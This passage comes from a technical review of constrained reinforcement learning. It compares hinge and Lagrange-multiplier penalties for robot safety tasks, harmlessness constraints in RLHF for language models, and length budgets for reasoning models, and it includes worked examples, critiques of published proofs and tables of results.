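| Car Button | 0.70, 23.4 | 0.52, 25.8 | 4.5 | 11.8 |
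| Car Goal | 27.1, 24.0 | 27.7, 26.8 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| Point Button | 10.15, 24.4 | 9.05, 24.1 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| Point Goal | 23.8, 23.7 | 21.8, 22.0 | 3.1 | 7.1 |

Adding the hinge shortened recovery on every task and brought all nine average costs within the limit, compared with five for PPO-Lagrangian. Reward rose on eight tasks, mostly by a little. This is good evidence that a hinge and a multiplier together work better than a multiplier alone, at least for getting back to safety. It is weaker evidence for CSPO's particular scaling, because APPO, the augmented Lagrangian from the previous section, recovered even faster on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah, FOCOPS also earned a reward of 2,871 at a cost of 20.3, well ahead of CSPO.

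CSPO also had an advantage in tuning, because its α was set to 0.3 for the navigation tasks and 0.85 for the running tasks, while P3O used a weight of 20 for every task. An automatic rule that sets α to the excess cost divided by the limit controlled costs about as well but did not reliably improve reward.

In this comparison, P3O earned a reward of 1,255 on Hopper at a cost of 24.4. That was twice PPO-Lagrangian's reward at nearly the same cost, but less than CSPO's.

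Sun and colleagues report much worse results for P3O. On the two Goal tasks, it earned rewards of 0.8 and −0.1, compared with 21 and 24 for FCPO. Its cost was 286 on the humanoid, more than eleven times the limit, but only 1 on PointCircle, well below the limit. They attribute these results to the weight, which is hard to set, and say that too large a weight keeps the policy from ever approaching the limit.

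That explanation is incomplete. In theory, an oversized hinge weight doesn't change which policy is best, so the excess caution has to come from noise and overshooting during training. And in the comparison by Dai and colleagues in the previous section, P3O earned good rewards on both Goal tasks while staying within the limit. Such large differences between two versions of the same algorithm probably come from the code and the settings. Sun and colleagues' table also uses only one training seed per method, and FCPO exceeded the limit on both Goal tasks, with costs of 30 and 31.

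Reports on PPO-Lagrangian disagree in the same way. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that PPO-Lagrangian's cost swung widely and often exceeded the limit of 25. In *SteinGate* (2026), its cost stayed above the limit for long periods, and CPO's ended near or above it. In *CSPO*, PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was never more than 5.5 above the limit. When a new method outperforms PPO-Lagrangian or P3O, the comparison therefore covers only the particular implementation tested.

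Tomilin and colleagues give the fairest recent comparison, because they were introducing a benchmark and had no algorithm of their own to promote. They trained seven constrained methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, for 500 million steps and with ten runs for most settings. No method was best everywhere, but P3O and FOCOPS were the strongest overall. Across the 24 task levels, P3O earned the highest safe reward on 8 and stayed within the limit on 71%, while PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit most often.

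Four years after its publication, P3O still earns competitive rewards, but it breaks the limit on more than a quarter of these tasks. It has also become a standard baseline. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (November 2026) compares its method with P3O, PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and FOCOPS on four Goal tasks.

### Legged robots

Walking robots are a harder test because a single controller has to respect many different limits at once, such as those on joint torque and body height. They also have more to gain from constraints. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) point out that good walking controllers usually depend on many reward terms, whose weights take engineers a long time to find. They replaced some of these terms with constraints and trained controllers for several legged robots of different builds to cross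 difficult terrain.

In 2023, Lee, Schroth and colleagues tested constrained algorithms on four-legged robots. *PPO-EAL* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) credits that work with showing that normalising the costs can improve penalty methods, as one would expect when a single weight applies to costs as different as torques and heights. The normalised version of P3O, called N-P3O, became the main baseline for later work on legged robots.

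*CaT* (2024), short for "constraints as terminations", uses a simpler method than N-P3O. When the robot breaks a limit, training treats the episode as if it might end there, so the robot could lose its future reward. In simulation on flat ground, after 2,000 rounds of training, CaT followed the commanded movements and kept to the torque limits better than N-P3O.

The penalty had to be gradual. When every breach ended the episode, the robot learned nothing, probably because an untrained robot is always breaking some limit and never gets far enough to earn a reward. With a suitable penalty, limits can also teach new behaviour. When *CaT* capped the height of the robot's body, the robot learned to walk in a crouch.

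Ding and colleagues combine a multiplier with a squared hinge inside PPO, and add a term that raises the multiplier when cost is increasing. In their published loss, the hinge acts on the predicted change in cost without P3O's offset. It therefore penalizes any update predicted to raise the cost, even far below the limit, and only the multiplier works to reduce a cost that is already over the limit. In simulation, they tested the method on balancing tasks, a seven-joint arm and a four-legged robot. They also moved a policy for fitting gears together to a real robot without further training, and it succeeded more often and pressed less hard on the parts.

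## Keeping a language model's answers harmless

Training a chatbot poses the same constrained problem as training the robots in the previous section. The policy is the language model, the state is the user's prompt plus the answer so far, and each action adds a token. The reward measures how helpful the finished answer is, the cost measures how harmful it is, and the designer limits the average cost. Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, since a refusal is safe but may be useless.

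In Safety Gym, the simulator counts unsafe steps. No simulator can count the harm in a text, so the scores have to come from people. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the *reward model*, learns a score r such that they prefer answer y to answer y′ with probability

σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

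Training then raises the scores of the language model's answers. A penalty of β times the KL divergence from the starting model keeps the language model from drifting into odd text that scores well. Only differences between rewards matter here, so adding 100 to every reward would change nothing. A *cost model*, which scores harm, needs a fixed zero because training compares its output with a limit.

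### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had annotators label each answer safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and then rank pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and for harm. If y₁ is the more harmful answer in a pair, the cost model minimises

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂))

where s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term ranks y₁ above y₂. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe answers below it. Separate rankings also made the annotators more consistent. They agreed on 69% of helpfulness rankings and 67% of safety rankings, but on only 62% when they had to give one overall preference.

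Dai and colleagues first wrote the limit as C ≤ 0 for every answer. They saw no straightforward way to guarantee that with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead and trained with PPO-Lagrangian. Their multiplier update is

new λ = λ exp(α λ (C̄ − d))

where α is a step size and C̄ is a moving average of the cost. This is dual ascent on the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive without a floor at zero. However, a low multiplier recovers slowly. With α = 0.04 and an excess of 5, one update raises a multiplier of 1 by 0.22, but a multiplier of 0.1 by only 0.002.

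The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot based on Meta's LLaMA, and ran three rounds of training. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. On their test prompts, human annotators judged 53.1% of the original model's answers harmful, and 2.45% of the final model's. The annotators also rated the final model as more helpful. These improvements can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round also used new preference data and new reward and cost models, and from the second round on, the researchers added prompts that had tricked the model.

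A separate comparison tested fixed weights on the whole cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness too much, weights of 5 or more favoured safety too much, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the multiplier. Because the comparison included only seven weights, it could easily have missed a better one between 2 and 5.

### When safe answers offset unsafe ones

When a limit applies to the average cost, safe answers can offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though its second answer is unsafe.

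To show the effect in training, they selected prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below zero, though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Safe RLHF barely improved safety on these prompts because the multiplier increases only when the average cost is above zero. At the end of training, about a third of the answers in each batch of 128 were still unsafe.

Their method, RePO, returns to the original limit on every answer. It puts the hinge inside the average and maximises

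E[r − λ max(0, C)] − β KL

For the two answers above, the average hinge is (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, so the penalty stays above zero until the second answer is safe.

#### Splitting the batch

Because PPO works with advantages, the hinge is awkward to apply. If the cost critic predicts 12 and the answer costs 5, the cost advantage is −7, yet the answer is unsafe. RePO therefore sorts each batch by the cost itself:

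- for safe answers (C ≤ 0), the objective contains only the reward advantage, A_R;
- for unsafe answers, it contains (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ).

This is not quite the gradient of the average hinge. Let V be the cost that the critic predicts for a prompt. Leaving clipping and the KL penalty aside, the cost term follows the gradient of

E[max(0, C)] − V P(C > 0)

with V held fixed. Once the answers to a prompt are safe on average, V is negative, and the second term adds a flat charge for every unsafe answer. At V = −10, an answer with a cost of 1 has a cost advantage of 11. Early in training, V is often positive and the effect reverses. At V = 6, the cost term makes an unsafe answer with a cost of 5 *more* likely, because it is less harmful than the critic expected.

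#### Why the weight only rises

After each batch, RePO updates the weight:

new λ = min(λ_max, λ + α × average of max(0, C))

The hinge is never negative, so the weight λ can never fall. Peng and colleagues stress that λ is not a Lagrange multiplier here. The usual duality theorem requires some policy that stays strictly within the limit, but no policy can have an average hinge below zero. Their theorem covers the uncapped problem, where any remaining violation can make the penalty infinite. If every answer is safe, the penalty is zero at any weight, so a large weight does no harm in theory.

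A language model gives almost every text some small probability, so violations never quite stop and the weight keeps increasing. On Alpaca-7B, the weight started at 1, with a step size of 0.1 and a cap of 15. If the hinge averaged 5, the weight would reach the cap in 28 updates, and RePO would use a fixed weight from then on.

#### Results

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with two stages of supervised training on preferences, first for helpfulness and then for safety. They trained Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, a smaller and newer model:

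| Model | Method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
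| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF's results show how low-cost answers can offset unsafe ones in an average. On Llama3.2-3B, its average cost was almost 7 below the limit, yet nearly a quarter of its answers were unsafe.

The cost model that scored these answers had also guided the training, so its scores may overstate their safety. Judgments by GPT-4o are a useful check, and they also favour RePO. The share of answers GPT-4o judged safe is lower, mainly because most of the prompts came from other, harder collections. On 100 prompts from the original test set, it judged 94% of RePO's Alpaca answers safe, against 81% for Safe RLHF. On prompts that invite dangerous practical advice, such as holding soda in the mouth for an hour to remove plaque, the figures were 49% and 22%. When GPT-4o compared the two methods directly on the original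 test prompts, RePO won 63% to 18% on Alpaca-7B, but on Llama3.2-3B each won 42%.

The Alpaca baseline was the published model from the first round of Safe RLHF, not the safer third-round model. Peng and colleagues also kept the limit on average cost at 0, although both Safe RLHF models finished far below it. A stricter limit, like the −3 that Dai and colleagues used later, is the simplest way to address compensation. A fair test would have set the limit below the cost Safe RLHF had already reached.

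### A fixed hinge on average harm

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, put the hinge back outside the average. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

R(π) − κ max(0, E[c] − d)

with a fixed weight κ, plus the usual KL penalty. The cost c comes from a classifier and lies between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe). As shown earlier, this objective is equivalent to a Lagrangian whose multiplier is capped at κ and adjusts instantly. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also caps the multiplier but updates it gradually, in a test on a language model with 70 million parameters.

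CS-RLHF applies the cost gradient only when a batch's average cost exceeds the limit. The loss in the paper's appendix has the wrong sign on this term, so minimising it would raise the cost, but the gradient in the main text is correct. The published cost objectives of all three methods also clip with a minimum, whereas P3O uses a maximum for the reasons given in the previous section.

#### A bound on the violation

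Pandit and colleagues prove that the hinge keeps the excess below any chosen ε if the weight is large enough. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalised score and π* the best feasible policy. The proof has three steps:

1. π* pays no penalty, so its score is simply R(π*).
2. π̂ has the highest score, so R(π̂) − κ max(0, g(π̂)) ≥ R(π*).
3. Rearranging gives max(0, g(π̂)) ≤ (R(π̂) − R(π*))/κ.

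The left side of the last line is never negative, so π̂ is at least as helpful as π*. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the right side is at most R_max/κ, and a weight of

κ ≥ R_max/ε

keeps the excess at or below ε. This is the constant in the paper.

However, the theorem assumes only that rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, while the proof treats R(π*) as non-negative. With negative rewards allowed, R(π̂) − R(π*) can be as large as 2R_max, so the weight has to be twice as large:

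κ ≥ 2R_max/ε

A small example shows that the published constant can be too small. Suppose a model can give a safe answer with a reward of −1, exactly at the limit, or an unsafe one with a reward of 1 and an excess of 0.15. Here R_max = 1, so for ε = 0.1 the paper's formula gives κ = 10. The unsafe answer then scores 1 − 10 × 0.15 = −0.5, which is higher than the safe answer's −1, and its excess of 0.15 is above the allowed 0.1. At κ = 20, the unsafe answer scores −2, which is lower than the safe answer's score. The case is realistic because reward models do produce negative scores. The KL penalty raises the required κ further, by β/ε times the divergence of π* from the starting model.

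Unlike the exact-penalty theorem, the bound needs neither the correct multiplier nor a convex problem, only a training run that finds the best policy. But it is far too loose for the weights in use. The settings clip reward scores at 50, and the main experiments used κ = 20. The corrected bound then allows an excess of 2 × 50/20 = 5, even though the cost can never exceed 1. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.1 would take a weight of 1,000. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that they use a moderate weight and ignore R_max in practice.

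#### Changing the weight

They tested other weights on ordinary prompts and on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. When the weight varied between 3 and 10, nearly half of the previously unsafe jailbreak answers became safe. With a fixed weight of 30, every answer was safe according to their cost model, but many scored low on helpfulness.

As in the robot experiments, the loss at 30 probably comes from noise and overshooting. Small batches may contribute, since the settings put only four answers on each GPU at a time. If the program applies the hinge to averages of so few answers, one bad answer can switch on the penalty for the whole group.

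#### Human comparisons

Human judges compared CS-RLHF with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks. For harmlessness, they preferred CS-RLHF 677 times and Safe RLHF 455 times, with 40 ties. For helpfulness, they preferred CS-RLHF 602 times and Safe RLHF 503 times, with 67 ties. If a tie counts as half a win, CS-RLHF's win rate was 59% for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness. The paper's summary gives about 60% for both, which overstates the helpfulness result. Against SACPO, CS-RLHF won 60% of the helpfulness comparisons but only 52% of the harmlessness comparisons.

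### How much the hinge explains

CS-RLHF changed the cost model as well as the penalty. Pandit and colleagues argue that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words instead of meaning. For example, one answer told a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick, and the cost model rated it unsafe. Of 1,000 answers from Safe RLHF's test data, 466 were safe, and the cost model marked 422 of those as unsafe. A classifier trained on the same data made this mistake 22 times.

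The first of these figures is hard to reconcile with the 86% to 96% accuracy that Dai and colleagues reported in their first round and for their later, combined cost model. Pandit and colleagues blame the ranking term in the cost model's loss. With k answers to a prompt there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, so they argue that the rankings outweigh the labels. In their example, a very safe answer has a cost of −0.9, and with five answers the rankings push a slightly less safe one above zero. But Safe RLHF's published loss includes both safety labels in every comparison, so the number of label terms grows with the number of rankings. With one label term per comparison, the less safe answer settles at −0.45, which is still safe. The old cost model may well be oversensitive, but this argument does not explain why.

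To separate the two changes, Pandit and colleagues trained all four combinations. Human evaluators judged the answers to a sample of the paper's own prompts and to the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench, a public collection:

| Cost model | Penalty | Own prompts: safe | Own prompts: safe and helpful | JailbreakBench: safe | JailbreakBench: safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
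| Old | Hinge | 70.3% | 63.0% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New | Multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New | Hinge | 93.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% | 85.5% |

On JailbreakBench, replacing the multiplier with the hinge raised safety by 10.5 percentage points with the old cost model and 20.5 with the new one. The new cost model added 14 points with the multiplier and 24 with the hinge. Together, the two changes added 34.5 points. The hinge accounts for 15.5 of these, or 45%, when its gain is averaged over the two possible orders of making the changes. On the paper's own prompts, its share is 42%. WildGuard, an automatic safety classifier from another group, ranked the four combinations in the same order.

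The hinge therefore seems to explain a little under half of the gain, and the cost model the rest. But the multiplier may have been at a disadvantage in the third row, where costs between 0 and 1 replaced costs that could reach double digits. Its step size depends on the units of the cost, and the paper does not report retuning it.

### Limits on each answer or on the average

Pandit and colleagues reject per-answer limits because they think such limits require a worst-case constraint over all possible answers and make training brittle. The objection applies to a rule that no answer may ever exceed the limit, since the single worst answer would then determine whether the model satisfies the rule. It is weaker against RePO, which averages the hinge over answers, so a terrible answer with a probability of one in a million adds only a millionth of its cost to the penalty.

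Their own method also has the problem that RePO addresses. Keeping the cost between 0 and 1 prevents one extremely safe answer from cancelling several unsafe ones, but safe answers can still offset unsafe ones in the average. If the classifier scores nearly every answer close to 0 or 1, the average cost is roughly the share of harmful answers, so a limit of 0.4 allows about 40% of answers to be harmful.

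The trained model was much safer than that, perhaps because the hinge penalty was active most of the time. The paper's settings list the limits as −0.4 and −0.5. This may be a sign convention, since the text elsewhere places the boundary at 0.5. But if the program used the negative numbers, every answer exceeded the limit, and the hinge penalty acted as a fixed weight of 20 on the whole cost.

Pandit and colleagues use a per-answer hinge to choose among finished answers. The model writes ten answers to a prompt, and the program picks the one with the highest r − κ max(0, c − d). They describe this as more conservative than a hinge on the average. On 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the selected answers safe, compared with 49 using Safe RLHF's model and scores.

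A designer who needs nearly every answer to be safe has good reason to prefer RePO's per-answer limit if the cost model is accurate. If the cost model is oversensitive, a per-answer hinge penalises every false alarm, whereas an average can stay within the limit despite some of them. None of these papers tests the two hinges with the same cost model, which would be the natural way to decide between them.

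Limits on individual answers are easier to state in supervised training, where the answers are fixed in advance. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies a constraint to each training example. Its data combines ordinary instructions with unsafe prompts, each of which is paired with a standard refusal.

### Limits with statistical confidence

Even a limit on average cost is hard to verify, because the average can only be estimated from a sample of answers. HC-RLHF (2025) addresses this by replacing the plain limit with a high-confidence guarantee, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026). It uses the Seldonian framework, in which a model must pass a statistical safety test before the algorithm returns it.

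Suppose 1,000 test answers have an average cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 10. The average is below a limit of 0, but its standard error is 0.32, so the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about +0.02, and the model would fail a test at that level. Such a test makes a model less likely to pass because of a lucky sample, but safe answers can still offset unsafe ones within the average. A follow-up method, RAD (2026), therefore constrains the whole distribution of costs.

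### Multipliers without reinforcement learning

The KL penalty makes the Lagrangian better behaved for language models than for many robots. For any multiplier λ, the best policy has a closed form:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp((r − λc)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model and the symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Each answer becomes more or less likely according to its reward minus the price of its cost. There is one best policy for each multiplier, so the ties in Two Routes disappear. If the starting policy takes each route half the time and β = 1, the odds of route B at multiplier λ are exp(10 − 10λ). At λ = 1.04, the policy takes B on 40% of trips, and no other mixture scores as well.

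Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this formula to avoid reinforcement learning. Taking logarithms and subtracting one answer from another gives

(r₁ − λc₁) − (r₂ − λc₂) = β log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − β log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))

The right side contains only probabilities from the two language models, so those probabilities can replace the score in the preference formula. Training then becomes ordinary supervised learning on pairs of answers. Primal-dual DPO alternates this kind of training with dual ascent. It fits the policy for the current multiplier, measures the average cost of the new policy's answers, and updates the multiplier.

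#### A price for a frozen model

Chittepu and colleagues leave the language model unchanged. Their method, LARA, chooses a multiplier λ once, from a small set of prompts, and uses r − λc to select among the model's answers. The average cost under the formula above can only fall as λ rises. It falls at a rate of Var(c)/β, where Var(c) is the average variance of the cost among answers to the same prompt. A binary search therefore finds the multiplier at which the average cost meets the limit.

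They tried several limits on Llama-3.2-3B, picking the best of 20 answers each time:

| Limit on average cost | Multiplier | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | cannot be met |

The multiplier is zero when the limit has no effect and rises steeply as the limit approaches the lowest cost the model can reach. Near that minimum, the selected answers differ little in cost, so even a large increase in the multiplier barely lowers their average cost. LARA cannot get below the minimum because it can only choose among answers the model already gives.

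On 1,024 test prompts, LARA with the best of several answers balanced helpfulness and safety better than the other methods that leave the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF did better overall. LARA avoids training the model, but the model has to write many answers to every question. The multiplier is tied to the limit only when the program selects among complete answers, and is a heuristic in methods that steer each token.

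Raising the multiplier from 0 to its calibrated value of 0.6 made answers much safer as scored by separate reward and cost models, but it hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's ratings. GPT-4o-mini's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models, so it was probably rating general quality on both scales.

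## Keeping a language model within a token budget

A language model can solve a maths problem in 500 tokens or in 20,000. Reinforcement learning tends to push it towards longer answers, which take more computing and keep the user waiting. Length is easier to limit than harm, because a program can count tokens exactly without a cost model.

### Why answers get longer

Some of the extra length is useful. In *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's researchers varied a trained model's weights along the main directions in which training had moved them. Between about 1,500 and 8,000 tokens, the reward rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the average answer length. A longer answer gives the model room to check a step or abandon a failed approach.

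Some of it comes from the training algorithm. Most work on reasoning models uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO without a critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and answer i, with reward rᵢ, has the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

The original version also divides each answer's loss by its length. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, training lowers each token's probability with a weight of 0.001 when the answer has 1,000 tokens, but only 0.0001 when it has 10,000. According to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), this favours longer wrong answers, and several open-source PPO programs divide the loss in the same way. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer ones than a model trained only on correct answers.

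An ordinary correctness reward doesn't counter this. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* that a correct answer receives the same reward whether it takes 50 tokens or 2,000.

### A fixed hinge before the cut-off

Training needs a maximum answer length because memory is limited. Counting answers cut off at that limit as wrong may penalize sound reasoning just for being long. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *DAPO* that this noise in the reward disrupted training. Leaving the cut-off answers out of the loss raised their model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30% to 36%.

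They also added a hinge, which they call Soft Overlong Punishment. An answer of L tokens has a charge of

- 0 up to 16,384 tokens;
- (L − 16,384)/4,096 from there to the cut-off at 20,480 tokens.

Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones −1, so the scores are:

| Length | Charge | Score if correct | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 16,384 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 18,432 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
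| 20,480 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Even a correct answer that reaches the cut-off scores higher than a short wrong one. Adding the hinge after two other changes raised accuracy from 38% to 41%.

Magistral uses the same shape with a maximum penalty of 0.1, while a correct answer scores 0.9 more than a wrong one in the right format. Halfway between the penalty-free length and the cut-off, the penalty is only 0.05. It is meant to signal that the cut-off is near, not to make answers short. Mistral's researchers wanted answers to keep growing, and raised the penalty-free length from 16,000 tokens to 24,000 and then 32,000 during training.

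*ReSPO* (2026) still uses this hinge, with a penalty that starts at 4,096 tokens and reaches 1 at 8,192. In a test on an arithmetic puzzle, however, *VL Norm* (2025) found that the hinge produced the shortest answers of the methods compared, which limited exploration and performance.

### LACONIC

A fixed hinge limits each answer and does not control the average. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, set a budget B for the average length instead, so that hard questions can use more tokens than easy ones. Their method combines a hinge with a multiplier. The policy maximises the average of

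r − λ max(0, (L − B)/B)

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. After each batch with average length L̄, dual ascent updates the multiplier:

new λ = min(Λ, max(0, λ + η(L̄/B − 1)))

Here Λ is a cap on the multiplier. The policy's charge contains a hinge, but the multiplier's update uses the plain average excess. With a budget of 2,000 and λ = 0.2, four answers to one question might score as follows:

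| Answer | Length | Hinge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,500 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct | 3,000 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 3,500 | 0.75 | −0.15 |

The average length is 2,250 tokens, or 12.5% over the budget, so a step size of 0.01 raises λ by 0.00125. If the multiplier followed the average hinge, it could never fall, and the same is true of the weight in RePO's per-answer hinge for harm. With the plain excess, λ falls when the average length is under the budget, and once it reaches zero the model trains on correctness alone.

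Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) had published the same combination two months earlier in *LEASH*. They score wrong answers −1 and clip every score to between −1 and 1, so a wrong answer gets no extra penalty for its length.

#### Why the plain charge failed

Without the hinge, the standard Lagrangian penalty is λ(L − B)/B, which rewards the model for every token it saves below the budget. Liu and colleagues tried this penalty on Qwen-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, with a budget of 550 tokens. Early in training, answers shrank to fewer than 10 tokens on average and training accuracy fell from 40% to 8%. The model later recovered and matched LACONIC's final accuracy of 37.2%, using 576 tokens to LACONIC's 566.

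Liu and colleagues blame the constant incentive to shorten. That incentive can stay strong even when the multiplier λ is small, because GRPO's normalisation cancels λ in groups whose answers all earn the same reward. Suppose the budget is 1,500 tokens and the model writes four wrong answers of 800, 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400 tokens. Their rewards are equal, so only the length penalty separates them. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether λ is 0.1 or 0.0001. Training strongly favours the shortest wrong answer unless λ is exactly zero. With the hinge, the penalty is zero below the budget, so all four answers have the same score and none has an advantage.

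Lee and colleagues describe this mechanism for wrong answers, but their experiments support it less strongly than the arithmetic does. Training collapsed in all three runs that gave wrong answers a length term, even with a weight of 0.01. It also collapsed in one of the two runs without that term. The published formula for the length term has the opposite sign from their explanation, so it would favour longer wrong answers.

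A hinge penalty still has the problem above the budget. If four wrong answers all exceed the budget, their advantages again depend only on length, however small λ is. The penalty is zero within the budget, though, so it cannot drive answers down to ten tokens.

#### A cap on the multiplier

Too high a multiplier would make a short wrong answer better than a long correct one. A wrong answer within the budget scores 0, and a correct answer of length L > B scores 1 − λ(L − B)/B. The correct answer wins if

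λ < B/(L − B)

This condition is strictest at the maximum length, L_max, so Liu and colleagues set the cap at

Λ = B/(L_max − B)

For a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the cap is 1. At the cap, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens scores the same as a short wrong one, so a careful designer would stay slightly below it. For a budget of 1,500, the formula gives 0.6, but Liu and colleagues used 0.15 and 0.3 in their tests of step sizes. DAPO's rewards of 1 and −1 double the gap between correct and wrong answers, which doubles the cap.

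The cap can prevent the model from meeting the budget. Suppose half the questions are easy, with correct answers of either 500 or 1,500 tokens, and half are hard and need 3,500. With the longer easy answers, the average is 2,500. A plain multiplier would shorten the easy answers and bring the average down to 2,000 with no loss of accuracy. Under the hinge, easy answers incur no penalty at either length, so the model has no reason to shorten them. Only the hard answers are penalized, and at λ = 1 they still score 0.25, which is better than giving up. The average therefore stays at 2,500.

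#### A bound on the lost reward

Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the hinge can cost compared with the best policy for the original budget, π*. They assume that the cap is high enough to enforce the budget, which rules out the example above, and that training finds the best policy for each multiplier and settles. Let π̂ be the final policy, λ̂ its multiplier and H the average hinge. The proof has three steps:

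1. π̂ has the highest score at λ̂, so R(π̂) − λ̂H(π̂) ≥ R(π*) − λ̂H(π*). Since H(π̂) is never negative, R(π*) − R(π̂) ≤ λ̂H(π*).
2. For any length up to L_max, max(0, L − B) is at most L(L_max − B)/L_max. The average length under π* is at most B, so H(π*) ≤ (L_max − B)/L_max.
3. The multiplier is at most B/(L_max − B). Multiplying the two limits gives

R(π*) − R(π̂) ≤ B/L_max

With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the bound is 0.5, or 50 percentage points of accuracy. A model that could reach 50% accuracy within the budget might fall to zero without violating the bound. Guaranteeing a loss of at most one point would require a maximum of 200,000 tokens. The cap would then be about 0.01, which may be too low to enforce the budget.

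The result of the first step is more informative. If the multiplier settled at 0.1 and the best policy's average hinge were 0.2, the loss would be at most two points, but nobody knows that average in advance.

#### Results

The main experiment used DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model that had already had reinforcement learning on maths. Training cut answers off at 4,000 tokens. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks:

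| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| GRPO with the cut-off only | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| Plain charge, budget 1,500 | 47.4% | 3,281 |
| LACONIC, budget 1,500 | 48.3% | 2,119 |
| LACONIC, budget 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |

With a budget of 2,000 tokens, LACONIC more than halved response length and lost 0.8 percentage points of average accuracy. The cut-off on its own saved 1,692 of the 2,714 tokens. Accuracy fell more on the hard questions of AIME 2024, from 38.8% to 34.8%, but a four-point gain on the Minerva benchmark offset this in the average. At a budget of 1,500, the hinge penalty gave higher accuracy and shorter responses than the plain penalty, which produced responses only slightly shorter than the cut-off alone did.

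Liu and colleagues also compared the multiplier with fixed weights on the same hinge, at a budget of 1,000 tokens. A weight of 0.01 left answers at 2,897 tokens, and a weight of 0.05 cut them to 1,528 but reduced accuracy to 41.5%. LACONIC's multiplier reached 47.1% accuracy with 1,643 tokens, and step sizes from 0.001 to 0.01 gave nearly the same results. In *LEASH*, the multiplier's advantage was less consistent. With a 4-billion-parameter model and a target of 8,000 tokens, a fixed weight of 0.2 gave 69.9% accuracy with 12,072 tokens, and a multiplier that started at 0.2 gave 70.1% with 12,042.

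#### Why test answers exceeded the budget

During training, LACONIC kept the average length near the budget. On the benchmarks, every version of DeepScaleR exceeded it:

| Budget | Average test length | Above the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,462 | 23% |
| 1,750 | 2,410 | 38% |
| 1,500 | 2,119 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 1,643 | 64% |

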